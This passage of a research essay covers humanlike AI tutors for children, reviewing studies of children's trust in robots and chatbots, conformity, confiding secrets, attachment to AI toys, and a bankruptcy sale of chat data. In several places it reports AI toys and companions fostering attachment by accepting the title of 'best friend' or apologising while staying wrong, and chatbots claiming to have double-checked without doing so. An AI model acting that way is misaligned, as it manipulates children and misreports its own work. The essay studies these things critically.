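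> "Getting two wrong in a row is frustrating, and there's no rush. You were right to change 1/2 into 2/4. But 3/8 is less than the half you started with, so it can't be the answer. You have two quarters and one more quarter. How many quarters is that?"

The first sentence acknowledges how she feels without claiming that the tutor feels anything. The reply no longer includes "You're so clever", because a child who has just called herself stupid has little reason to believe it, but she can check for herself that she changed 1/2 into 2/4. The correction is direct and includes a reason, and the reply ends with a question she can probably answer. Asking questions has another advantage, since children trusted a robot more when it asked about them but not when it confided in them.

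The rewritten reply may be too long for some nine-year-olds, so the tutor could send it in two parts. It also leaves out emojis, which don't always make a tutor seem friendlier. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors checked messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. About a fifth of the tutors' edits changed the persona or tone. One tutor said the model's frequent use of emojis "comes across as a bit fake" and that students noticed.

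A company can sort the rest of its script by asking what would have to be true for each line to be honest. Searching for the word "I" is a useful start, but it flags lines that may be accurate, such as "I've made the next one a bit easier," and misses promises of loyalty such as "You'll never be alone again."

Nobody has compared how children respond to replies like these, so the company should also test the rewrite. It could give one group of children the relational reply, a second the same reply without the promise, and a third the rewritten version. To test warmth alone, all three replies should include the hint about quarters, because the better hint in the rewritten version could otherwise explain any advantage it had. The company could then count how many children in each group try again after a mistake and how many can add 1/3 and 1/6 the next day.

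## Keeping a child's trust in line with the tutor's accuracy

A girl should believe her tutor when it correctly tells her that 3/8 is the wrong answer, but not when it confidently teaches her a wrong rule. By about five, children are fairly good at withdrawing their trust in what a robot tells them when it makes obvious mistakes. There is much less reason to expect this of a child using a chatbot, whose wrong answers can sound exactly like its right ones. The experiments on how children react to mistakes used scripted or remote-controlled robots, often on video. The evidence from live language models comes from adults and from children who were building chatbots rather than learning from them.

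### The selective trust task, step by step

Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues, in *What?*, ran the task with children aged three to five and two live NAO robots, Casey and Taylor. The main part had three stages:

1. The robots name four familiar objects. One robot is always right and the other is always wrong, for example by calling a car a book.
2. Each robot calls a different unfamiliar object a "ferber", and the experimenter asks the child for the ferber. If she believes the accurate robot, she hands over the object it named.
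3. Both robots call their objects a "gilly", but the experimenter asks for a "cheena", a word neither robot has used. If the child believes that the accurate robot has found the gilly, the cheena must be the other object.

Children trusted the accurate robot more in only some of these situations, so the results only partly matched earlier ones with puppets. The last stage is hard because a three-year-old may trust the accurate robot and still fail to work out which object is left over.

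In the more common version, the informants give the same object different names, and the researcher often asks the child beforehand which informant she wants to consult. The informant she chooses isn't always the one she then believes, a mismatch also seen in the three-year-olds in the Montreal pointing experiment.

One child's score means very little. A child who guesses on all four trials has a 31% chance (5 in 16) of siding with the accurate informant at least three times. Researchers therefore compare averages across many children, and a parent who tries the task once at home can't conclude much from the result.

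### How children treat a machine's mistakes

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, gave each of 120 Singaporean children aged three to five a single informant, either a NAO robot or a woman. This is closer to using a tutor at home than choosing between two informants would be. The informant named familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then named new ones. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman copied the robot's movements to keep the comparison fair. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so that the child would not feel pressure to agree with the informant.

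Children accepted new names from the accurate robot about as readily as from the accurate woman. Children younger than about four years and seven months accepted fewer names from an inaccurate robot than from an inaccurate woman, while older children distrusted both about equally. *Do children really have a trust bias?*, an earlier conference abstract by Li and Yow, had reported this gap for the whole group of 120, which suggested that five-year-olds would show it too.

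In 2024, Stower, Kappas and Sommer published results that seem to point the other way. They showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person naming objects. Depending on the group, the robot, the person or both named the familiar objects correctly. Children favoured whichever one had been right, and leaned towards the robot when both had been.

Children also liked the robot more, and mistakes had little effect on this. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that children more often chose the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret. They thought the inaccurate person, but not the inaccurate robot, had made mistakes on purpose. A child may therefore keep confiding in a tutor after learning to doubt its answers.

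### Losing trust and regaining it

*Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) measured how children gain, lose and regain trust in a partner. Each of 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven or nine played a live guessing game with either a woman or a NAO robot. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, the partner guessed first, and then the child guessed. The partner was always right at first, then always wrong, then always right again. The researchers counted how many rounds passed before the child copied the partner three times in a row, then how many before the child chose the other box three times in a row, and then how many before the child started copying again.

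Children treated the person and the robot much the same, even though they thought the robot had far less of a mind. Three-year-olds tended to trust the person more and seven-year-olds the robot, but the evidence for these tendencies is weak because only about a dozen children of each age played with each partner. Regaining trust also seemed to depend partly on the child. It was related to how well the child could switch between rules, among three-year-olds who played with the person and seven-year-olds who played with the robot.

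The game differs from tutoring in two important ways. Neither partner could see the doll, so as far as the child knew, a partner's success was luck. The game also had only two boxes, so a partner who was always wrong was as useful as one who was always right. The child could win every round by choosing the other box, whereas a tutor's wrong answer rarely reveals the right one.

*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) used a game more like a lesson. Over a video call, 168 American children aged four to seven saw recordings of a partner, either a NAO robot or a woman. On each of eight turns, the partner picked one of three made-up names for an object, and the child could choose the same name or a different one. The partner was right on the first four turns and wrong on the last four, and the child found out after each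 turn whether the partner had been right.

On the first turn, before children had any evidence of their partner's accuracy, about 61% copied the partner, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. After the partner made one mistake, 57% to 68% still did, depending on the group. After two mistakes, 7% to 43% did. Most children stopped copying an inaccurate partner after two mistakes, but someone had pointed out each mistake immediately.

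After an error, the partner also said "oops I made a mistake", added "I am so sorry", or boasted of having given the wrong answer. Older children were generally less trusting, but they kept following an apologetic robot for longer than an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, designers have reason to be wary of such humanlike cues, because the apology led to over-trust by keeping children's trust up while the robot went on being wrong.

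Children who believed the robot knew a lot of answers trusted it more. Believing it could think for itself made no difference to their trust, though it did among the three-year-olds Brink and Wellman studied.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Another experiment, *Children’s Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, found that four-year-olds preferred to ask a person for information, while five-year-olds increasingly preferred a technological source. Side by side, the age trends look contradictory:

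| Experiment | What the child decided | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | Whether to accept one informant's words | Forgave an inaccurate woman more than an inaccurate robot | Distrusted both equally |
| Stower and colleagues | Which of two informants to believe | Leaned towards the robot | Leaned more towards the person |
| *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants* | Whom to ask | Preferred the person | Moved towards the technology |
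| Di Dio and colleagues | Whether to copy one partner's guesses | Leaned towards the person | Leaned towards the robot at seven |
| Flanagan and colleagues | Whether to copy one partner's words | Trusted both partners more | Trusted less, but forgave a robot that apologised |

Much of the conflict between findings comes from differences in the tasks. When one informant is plainly right and the other plainly wrong, children of about five follow the accurate one, as they did in Montreal with both NAO and the truck-shaped Cozmo. Preferences for people or machines appear mainly when children can't use accuracy to choose, because both informants have been right or success looks like luck. Children then rely on something else, such as familiarity or how much fun the robot looks.

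Age explains some of the rest. Except in the experiment by Stower and colleagues, the youngest children favor people but stop doing so by about age five. Even that experiment may not be a full exception. Dolan reports that older children's preference for the person was clearest when the person had been reliable, as we would expect if children pay more attention to accuracy as they grow.

Whether children meet the robot in person or on video probably matters too. Stower's children watched videos at home with a parent guiding them, and a robot on a screen is a novelty that children don't have to be polite to. In Di Dio's game, the partner was in the room. But Flanagan and colleagues also used video and found no overall preference for the robot, so video alone can't account for Stower's result. None of these studies ran the same task both live and on video, which would test the effect of the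 format directly.

### Why a chatbot is a harder case

In nearly all these experiments, the mistakes were easy to detect. A four-year-old knows that a car isn't a book, and in Flanagan's game a buzzer sounded. Suppose instead that a chatbot tells a ten-year-old, "To divide fractions, flip the first one and multiply." This is close to the standard rule, which flips the second fraction. For 1/2 ÷ 1/4, the chatbot's version gives 1/2 instead of 2. A child who has never divided fractions has nothing to compare the rule with, and the chatbot can follow it with a neat worked example.

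A good record can also mislead her. Each robot was either always right or always wrong, while a chatbot might be right nine times in ten. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get four answers in a row right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. About two children in three would see a perfect record in a test as short as the first stage with Casey and Taylor. Real errors may also cluster in particular topics, so after a month of seeing it spell correctly, she would still know little about how accurate it is on fractions.

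When children can't check accuracy, they seem to go by how much an informant says. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro tested this with 225 French children aged 4 to 11 in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026). About half of the children heard one puppet say "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless, and another say "a dibleur is a bird", which might be false. Of these 114 children, 98 said the second puppet was better at explaining things, and children later tended to accept its names for new objects. The other children heard the second puppet make plainly false statements about familiar things, and they preferred the first puppet.

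In a second experiment, 159 children judged which of two speakers knew more. They thought a speaker who said dibleurs were birds "with a very long yellow beak" knew more than one who said only that they were birds. By about age five, they did this even when the speakers contradicted each other. Obvious details, such as that the birds had eyes, were less convincing.

Bernard and colleagues did not test a chatbot, but they point out that language models can produce detailed answers on almost any subject, and so may seem very competent before anyone has checked their accuracy. If so, a chatbot's long paragraph has an advantage over a parent's "I don't think that's right," whether or not the chatbot is correct. A more detailed answer also contains more claims that could be wrong.

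### Whether humanlike design makes people trust a chatbot more

The largest experiment on this question involved only adults. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,500 people in ten countries, who chatted with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. For 2,400 of them, in six countries, the experiment varied two sets of features. One was presentation, including a human name, emojis, informal language and uneven reply times. The other was sociability, including warmth, empathy and follow-up questions.

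When both sets were turned up, people rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale and wrote more to it. They did not think it was more intelligent or competent, and they did not trust it more in a game where they chose how many of 100 points to give it. The tests ruled out anything larger than a small average effect.

The effects on trust differed between countries, which the averages don't show. Brazilians who used the more humanlike chatbot said they trusted it more, while Japanese participants said they trusted the chatbot less when it had the humanlike presentation without the sociability. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

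This is good evidence against assuming that every humanlike cue raises trust. It is weaker evidence about tutors, because giving points to a partner is closer to social trust than to believing a fact. The conversations lasted about four minutes, and the chatbot could not claim to have a body or emotions. It is still unclear whether a ten-year-old would be more likely to believe the wrong fractions rule if Ollie taught it.

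### What children think makes a chatbot trustworthy

Children given the choice often build chatbots that sound confident. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, September 2026) describes 119 chatbots that 115 American learners aged 8 to 18 built on language models. The learners set several traits, including confidence and transparency, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A low-confidence chatbot said things like "I'm not sure, but...", while a high-confidence one simply asserted its answer. A highly transparent chatbot volunteered its limits and sources.

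| Builders | Chatbots | Average confidence | Average transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle school | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High school | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

The older students preferred a chatbot that was less certain and more open. Age may not be the reason, because the groups also attended different programmes. The youngest group attended a three-week summer programme, the middle group a two-day camp and the oldest an online course. All three programmes taught that chatbots make things up, so ignorance of this doesn't explain the younger children's choices.

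Some middle schoolers had a different idea of trustworthiness. Ten of their 34 hobby chatbots were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student, who had built two, called both "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because each did what it was meant to do. That is a reasonable way for a builder to judge a machine, but it shows that a question like "Do you trust this chatbot?" can be a poor measure of epistemic trust.

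Another student had turned confidence "way up" on a chatbot meant to be wrong, but set it to medium on a school chatbot so that people could correct that chatbot. This student understood that a confident tone is a setting. A third added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information, and was reassured when its displayed reasoning mentioned double-checking. But a chatbot can say this without checking anything, so a tutor that says "I've checked this" may raise a child's trust without being any more accurate.

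### What good calibration looks like

Suppose a tutor gives 200 answers, 180 right and 20 wrong. Ada accepts 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Bea is more careful and accepts 85% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones.

| | Ada | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 180 | 171 | 153 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 17 | 7 |
| All answers accepted, of 200 | 188 (94%) | 160 (80%) |
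| Share of accepted answers that are right | 91% | 96% |

Trust is well calibrated when a child is more willing to accept an answer the more likely it is to be right. A simple measure of this is the difference between how often she accepts right answers and how often she accepts wrong ones. The difference is 50 percentage points for Bea but only 10 for Ada, who accepts wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. Ada's trust would seem better matched to the tutor if we looked only at the total, because she accepts 94% of its answers and it is right 90% of the time.

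Because Bea is more cautious than Ada, she believes 10 fewer wrong answers but also misses 18 more right ones. Her caution helps her overall only if believing a wrong answer is more than 1.8 times as bad as missing a right one. That is probably true for a rule she will use in every later fractions lesson, but it may not be for a fact about a dinosaur's diet.

Bea loses fewer right answers if she checks the answers she doubts. She doubts 40, of which 27 are right. If checking leads her to accept 18 of those 27 and she still rejects the 13 wrong ones, she ends up with 171 right answers, the same as Ada, and 10 fewer errors.

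General suspicion doesn't help a child tell right answers from wrong ones. Cleo accepts half of the tutor's answers, 90 right and 10 wrong. She believes fewer errors than Ada does, but she also rejects 90 right answers, and the answers she accepts are still only 90% right. A tutor should have a standing notice such as "This program can make mistakes", which is accurate. But because the notice appears beside right and wrong answers alike, by itself it can only make a child more suspicious of all of them, as Cleo is.

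### Uncertainty, sources and invitations to check

A tutor that shows uncertainty about particular answers could do better than a general notice, provided it is less certain when it is wrong. Suppose it marks 30 of the 200 answers "I'm not sure about this one", and 12 of those are wrong, along with 8 of the 170 unmarked answers. A marked answer then has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with about 5% for an unmarked one, so checking the marked answers would be well worth a child's time. If the tutor marked 30 answers at random, only about three of them would be wrong, and the child would learn to doubt answers that were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

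Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that expressed uncertainty. That is encouraging, but a company also needs to know how many right answers its users stop accepting. It should compare the tutor's expressions of uncertainty with its errors before showing them to children, because a language model told to sound less sure may not express uncertainty about the answers it gets wrong.

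Sources help when a child can use them. Students in the chatbot-building study said that they put more trust in answers drawn from a known document, and that a citation let them check. A nine-year-old can use "See page 42 of your maths book", but a link to a university website is mostly useless to them. Such a link could even do harm, since children take extra information as a sign of knowledge, and a language model can cite a page that doesn't support its answer or doesn't exist. A tutor should therefore link only to material that the company has confirmed is there, and preferably show the relevant sentence or diagram.

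For mathematics, the most promising option is to invite the child to make a specific check. After teaching a rule for dividing fractions, the tutor could ask, "How many quarters fit into a half? Does the rule give the same number?" The child can find by drawing that the answer is two, while the faulty rule gives a half. This works even when the tutor has not detected its error, which is a large advantage over displaying uncertainty. "Always check important information" is much weaker because it doesn't tell the child how to check. Checks take time, so the tutor should save them for new rules and surprising results.

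Many facts can't be checked this way. A child can't work out for herself how a spider breathes, so the tutor should send her to a book or an adult when the answer matters. If she reports that the tutor was wrong, it should say what was wrong and show the corrected reasoning. An apology like "I'm so sorry" adds nothing she can check and may keep her trusting a tutor that hasn't improved.

A company can test these features by planting mistakes in the tutor's answers. It might give 60 children 30 answers each, three of them wrong, so that the tutor stays 90% accurate. Many more mistakes would make children suspicious and distort the results. The test would yield 1,620 decisions about right answers and 180 about wrong ones, enough to compare the two acceptance rates with and without a feature, though decisions by the same child aren't independent. Someone other than the tutor should ask what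 each child believes, as in Li and Yow's experiment, because children sometimes go along with an answer they doubt. The tester should then correct all three mistakes before the child goes home.

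## Limiting social pressure, secrets and attachment

A child may go along with a tutor's answer while privately doubting it. She may also tell the tutor something she hides from her parents, or find it hard to stop talking to it. Being good at spotting wrong answers won't protect her from any of this. Experiments with scripted or remote-controlled robots show that they can put some pressure on young children, but hardly anyone has tested whether humanlike design adds to it. Researchers have also studied current toys built on language models, but they watched children play with them only once or twice. For now, it makes more sense to limit what a tutor does, including what it stores and how it says goodbye, than to rely on changing how it looks.

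### Going along with a group of robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and on most turns they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on about a third of those turns.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with three NAO robots in place of his helpers. The robots answered aloud before the participant on each of 18 turns, and on 12 of those turns they all chose the same wrong line.

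| Participants | Who answered first | Accuracy when the others were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 adults | Nobody | Baseline for adults |
| 20 adults | Three people | Lower |
| 20 adults | Three robots | No reliable change |
| 21 children aged 7–9 | Nobody | Baseline for children |
| 22 children aged 7–9 | Three robots | Lower |

When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each turn had two wrong lines, so about half would have matched by chance. When the robots were right, children did no worse than those who worked alone, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

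The effect was modest. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the 22 children made about 64 mistakes in 264 judgements on those turns. Of these mistakes, 47 matched the robots' answers and 17 did not. If ordinary mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong lines, 17 of the 47 would have happened without the robots. The robots probably caused the other 30 or so, about one for every nine judgements.

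The experiment can't show whether the robots' humanlike bodies mattered, because it didn't test any children with plain talking boxes instead. Vollmer suggested to Bower, a Science News journalist, that children may see a robot as a social character rather than a machine. That would explain the result, but the experiment didn't test it. Vollmer and colleagues also had no group of children who answered after other children, so nobody knows whether classmates would have swayed them more. An adult ran each session, so the children may have assumed that the adult approved of the robots. Children may assume the same about a tutor that their school has chosen.

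Most tutoring puts less pressure on a child than a unanimous group would. Asch found that people conformed far less when even one member of the group disagreed with the rest, and people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist. A child typing to a single tutor has no group against her. But a company could recreate the group by giving a tutor like Ollie the otter two otter friends who always agree with him.

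### What a talking doll could and could not do

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a machine could change children's judgements of right and wrong. Forty children aged four to ten first decided alone whether five acts were OK. Two of the acts, hitting and teasing, were moral matters, and the other three were matters of convention, such as wearing a costume to daycare. Some children then played tic-tac-toe with an adult or with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that a researcher controlled. When these children answered again, their partner said every act was OK.

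Afterwards, 31 of the children took part in a test of rule-breaking. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked the child not to look in it, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult urged the child to open it.

| Partner | Children who answered the questions | Swayed moral answers? | Swayed answers about conventions? | Average wait before opening the box |
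|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doll | 12 | Yes | No | 4 min 58 s |
| Adult | 14 | No | Yes | 3 min 51 s |
| None | 14 | Baseline | Baseline | 4 min 53 s |

Only eight children opened the box early, and six of them were with the adult. The doll had almost no success.

The doll's effect on moral answers is less certain than it looks in the table. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.033), came from a group of 12 children, and was one of several comparisons. Some children may also have been testing the doll. One stared at Cayla and rejected her first verdict, then agreed with the next three. Another called her "very naughty" and moved the box out of her reach.

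Williams and colleagues think that some children treated Cayla, who looked and sounded like a toddler, as a younger child who needed to learn the rules. A tutor is in the opposite position because it has the answers and marks the work. The researchers expect that a machine with an adult's voice would have more influence, and that its influence would grow with time, but they have tested neither idea. The doll's failure with the box is therefore little reassurance about tutors.

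This study also did not compare Cayla with a more mechanical agent. Children who thought Cayla was more like a person were no more likely to agree with her, but only ten children answered that question, so the study could have missed a link unless it was very strong. Williams and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more humanlike agents were more persuasive.

A company could test its own tutor by having it wrongly question a correct answer, with Ollie on screen for half the children and a plain text box for the others. Each child would then type an answer for the tutor and write one on paper that the tutor couldn't see. If the correct answer is 3/4, a girl who types 3/8 but writes 3/4 has given in to pressure. If she writes 3/8 in both places, the tutor has persuaded her, and her over-trust needs a different remedy.

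### Why a child might confide in a machine

A child may confide in a machine because it doesn't look shocked, get angry or gossip to other children. It is also available at bedtime, when a worry may feel worse and a parent may be busy. A plain text box has most of these advantages, so it could attract secrets too. A system that says "You can tell me anything" would probably attract more, but nobody has compared the two designs with children.

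Williams and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Bethel and others in which children told a secret to a robot as readily as to an adult, after about the same amount of prompting. The secret was pretend, so the children risked little by telling it. Most of the nine- and twelve-year-olds who met Robovie said they could trust it with a secret.

This willingness to confide can be useful if the right person learns what the child said. Abbasi and colleagues studied robots and children's reports of their own wellbeing in 2022. *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions with a Social Robot* (2024) describes a follow-up in which children answered a robot's questions online over a longer period. It concludes that such sessions can track wellbeing over time, and that children's opinions of the robot held steady or improved. The purpose was to help clinicians notice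 children who might need care. That is a good argument for supervised assessment, but a weaker one for a homework program that collects the same worries without passing them on to anyone.

University of Cambridge researchers saw a three-year-old tell an AI toy "I'm sad". The toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested carrying on with the fun. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either.

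### What can happen to the secrets

The record of what a child confides can also last much longer than the child expects. Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company was trying to sell its platform along with private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts. About one in ten of those accounts belonged to a minor. Children had told the app's "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

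The first bidder, a company less than two days old, offered $10 million. According to the court filings that Hong describes, the proposed deal didn't require the company to keep the existing privacy protections. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice, Duncan (2026) added that the buyer would have no duty to delete data when users asked.

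The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. On 2 December, Character.AI announced a different arrangement in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The same bidder had won with an offer of more than $32 million, but would receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. Adults' chat histories would move to the new owner so that adults could keep using the app. The sale still needs a judge's approval, and the hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

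The sale excludes under-18s, so it would be wrong to say that the company has sold children's chats, but the exclusion may not protect everything that children wrote. A nineteen-year-old's account could contain what she typed at fifteen, and the states had argued that the law protects chats people wrote as minors. A twelve-year-old who gave a false age may count as an adult. In its announcement, the company also doesn't explain what will happen to the children's records the buyer isn't taking.

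A tutoring company can't guarantee how a future owner will handle children's conversations, so it shouldn't let its AI tutor say "this stays between us". The safest way to keep a conversation from passing to a new owner is to delete it before the company is sold.

### What attachment looks like

The Cambridge researchers filmed 14 young children at London children's centres with Gabbo, a conversational soft toy made by Curio. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes children hugging and kissing the toy and telling it they loved it. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo answered with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided".

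Goodacre cautions that the affection may simply reflect a vivid imagination. Children also hug teddy bears, and one play session can't show whether a child will come to depend on a toy. The researchers still recommend limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them.

Gabbo's reply about guidelines is a poor model for a transparent style because a five-year-old wouldn't understand it. A toy could say, "That's a kind thing to say. I'm a talking toy, so I can't love people, but I can play another game." A toy also doesn't need to interrupt every game to be honest. JMIR, a publisher of health research, reports that when a child told Gabbo it was time to sleep, the toy explained that it didn't sleep. Because the child had started that game, Gabbo could have said "Goodnight" without misleading the child.

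In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight American children aged six to eleven use Gabbo and two other Curio toys. One boy told his toy to "go to bed", but it kept talking because it recognised only "go to sleep" as the command to stop. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". One girl wanted her toy to have a phone number so that it could talk to the children at any time. But some children called their toys ugly or dumb, and the toys stayed friendly and often apologised.

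Some toys also say things that encourage attachment. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports on tests by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews children's media. Toys accepted the title of "best friend" and said they looked forward to their chats. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cites a study in which some teenagers' playful use of companion chatbots grew into strong attachment and overuse, but it warns against assuming the same of younger children.

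### Do companions make children lonely?

In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI companions may take the place of friends, or lonely young people may turn to AI for company. The second explanation fits the finding that adolescents with more anxiety and weaker family relationships tended to prefer the affectionate chatbot.

The second explanation alone can produce a large difference. Suppose companions have no effect on loneliness, and a school has 100 lonely pupils and 400 who aren't lonely. If 40% of the lonely pupils and 10% of the others use a companion, there will be 40 lonely users and 40 who aren't.

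| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Don't use one | 60 | 360 | 14% |

Users would be three and a half times as likely to be lonely, even though the companion had harmed nobody. Both explanations could also be true, if lonely pupils start using a companion and then see even less of their friends. Many users aren't looking for a friend. In Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*, Common Sense Media's head of research says most children and teenagers use companions for entertainment or out of curiosity.

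To find the cause, researchers would need to measure children's loneliness before they start using a tutor and then follow them for months. Better still, a company could randomly give half its users a tutor that says "I missed you" and the other half the same tutor without the line. An ethics board might reasonably object to giving children a feature that could make them dependent. It should object less to an experiment that removes the line from a product that already has it.

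Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025 offered another way to find out. The company had faced allegations that its characters encouraged sexual conversations and talk of self-harm with minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called the changes "extraordinary steps". Researchers could have compared users just under 18, who lost their chats, with those just over 18, who could keep them, measuring loneliness, sleep and time with friends before and after the change. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether the teenagers who lost a companion felt bereaved, spent more time with friends or moved to another app.

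The decision also shows why a character shouldn't promise to be there forever. A company can end a relationship that its product encouraged children to form, even when it is acting to protect them.

### Rules and warning signs

Nobody has tested the following rules over months of use. But they are easy to adopt and wouldn't stop a tutor from teaching well, even if fears about attachment turned out to be exaggerated.

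| Area | Rule | Warning sign in usage data |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Give a reason the child can check, and let her keep her answer | When questioned, children drop right answers about as often as wrong ones |
| Memory | Store what she can do, and delete what she said | Names, health problems or family troubles appear in stored notes |
| Goodbyes | Stop at the first request, however she words it | Children have to ask twice |
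| Session length | Finish when the planned work is done | Time rises but the number of problems solved does not |
| Referral | Involve a named adult if she may be unsafe or is often upset | She raises the same worry again after a referral |

An AI fractions tutor needs to remember that a child tends to add the denominators, but not that she was worried about spelling, much less that her parents are arguing. Without those details, it can't ask her about them later, and some children will miss that. It can still start the next lesson with the kind of problem she found hard.

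Dangol and colleagues asked children to finish comic strips about toys that remembered too much or too little. In one strip, a toy repeated a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin, and a girl decided never to tell it a secret again. In another, a toy forgot a child's friends and asked for a subscription to remember them. The girl who finished that strip tried to argue about the $4.99 monthly price. Companies should discuss any charge for memory with parents, not children.

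**Goodbyes.** The tutor shouldn't make leaving feel unkind, as "Aww, already? Just one more!" does. It can say "Bye. Next time we'll start with thirds", which still gives the child a reason to come back. It should understand "stop", "I'm done" and "go to bed", and shouldn't reply with a question. If the company closes the service or removes a character, it should warn parents early and give them a short explanation to read with the child. The character shouldn't make a farewell speech about how much it will miss the child.

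**Session length.** Some regulators set time limits, but these don't distinguish an hour of fractions from an hour of chat. Suppose a boy used to solve 10 problems in 20 minutes and now solves 12 in an hour. His time per problem has risen from two minutes to five. He may be stuck on a harder topic, or he may be staying for the company. If most of the extra messages have nothing to do with fractions, the tutor should steer him back to the work or end the session, and an adult should ask him how things are going. It is best to compare a child's use with his own earlier use, and to expect a rise before a test.

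**Referral.** Before the first lesson, the tutor should say that it can't keep a secret if someone might get hurt. If a girl then writes that her uncle hits her, it could reply, "You did the right thing by telling. I'm a computer program and can't keep you safe, so I'm letting Mrs Shah know now." Mrs Shah might be responsible for child protection at the girl's school. The alert shouldn't automatically go to her parents, because someone at home may be the danger. When a child has an ordinary worry, the tutor can suggest talking to a trusted adult and leave the choice to the child, because children would soon stop sharing their worries if it reported every sad remark.

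A trained person also needs to read serious alerts. Suppose 50 of a tutor's 10,000 users are in danger. A system that detects 45 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950 will produce about 145 alerts, roughly 100 of them false. Sending every alert straight to a family would frighten many people needlessly.

A company also has to check that its alerts arrive. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a campaign group's test of four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to parents' accounts. After questions about suicide and self-harm, two of the parents' accounts received a warning within 15 minutes. The other two had received nothing at least five days after testing ended. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail, but a tutoring company could run the same test every month and record how long a person takes to reply.

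The company doesn't need to keep every conversation to look for these warning signs. The software can count repeated requests to stop, or messages unrelated to the lesson, as they happen and then delete the text. A referral is the exception, since the adult needs to see what the child wrote. The company should store that message separately, let only the people handling the case read it, and set a date for deleting it.

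## Judging whether a humanlike tutor deceives a child

A tutor that keeps no secrets and stops the first time it is asked could still tell a child every Monday that it missed her. Many people would call that a lie, even if it did her no visible harm. The charge of deception depends on several separate claims, which hold for some humanlike cues and not for others. The charge is strong when a tutor says "I missed you" to a seven-year-old, but weak when it appears as an otter that waves. Most of the arguments come from writing about robot pets, toys and nannies rather than chatbots that teach.

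### The charge in five steps

The argument began with robot pets for lonely older people. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, objected to pets such as AIBO, a mechanical dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". He argued that owners could get the benefits of a pet's love only by believing, at some level, that the robot loved them back. He also argued that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, so a designer who encourages this mistake acts wrongly. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, applied a similar worry to young children in the care of robots.

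Against an AI tutor, the charge would go like this:

1. The tutor's presentation invites the child to believe that it has feelings or cares about her.
2. That belief is false, or nobody has good reason to think it true.
3. The child sincerely holds the belief and isn't just playing along.
4. The maker intends this or could have foreseen it.
5. The false belief harms the child, or wrongs her even if it does no harm.

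### What the design invites a child to believe

Some critics of the charge apply a strict test at the first step. According to Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sorell and Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into thinking it is a real human or animal. Ollie would clearly not be deceptive by this test, since few nine-year-olds think Ollie is a real otter. But a child who knows that a tutor is a machine may still think it misses her, and the charge is about that kind of belief.

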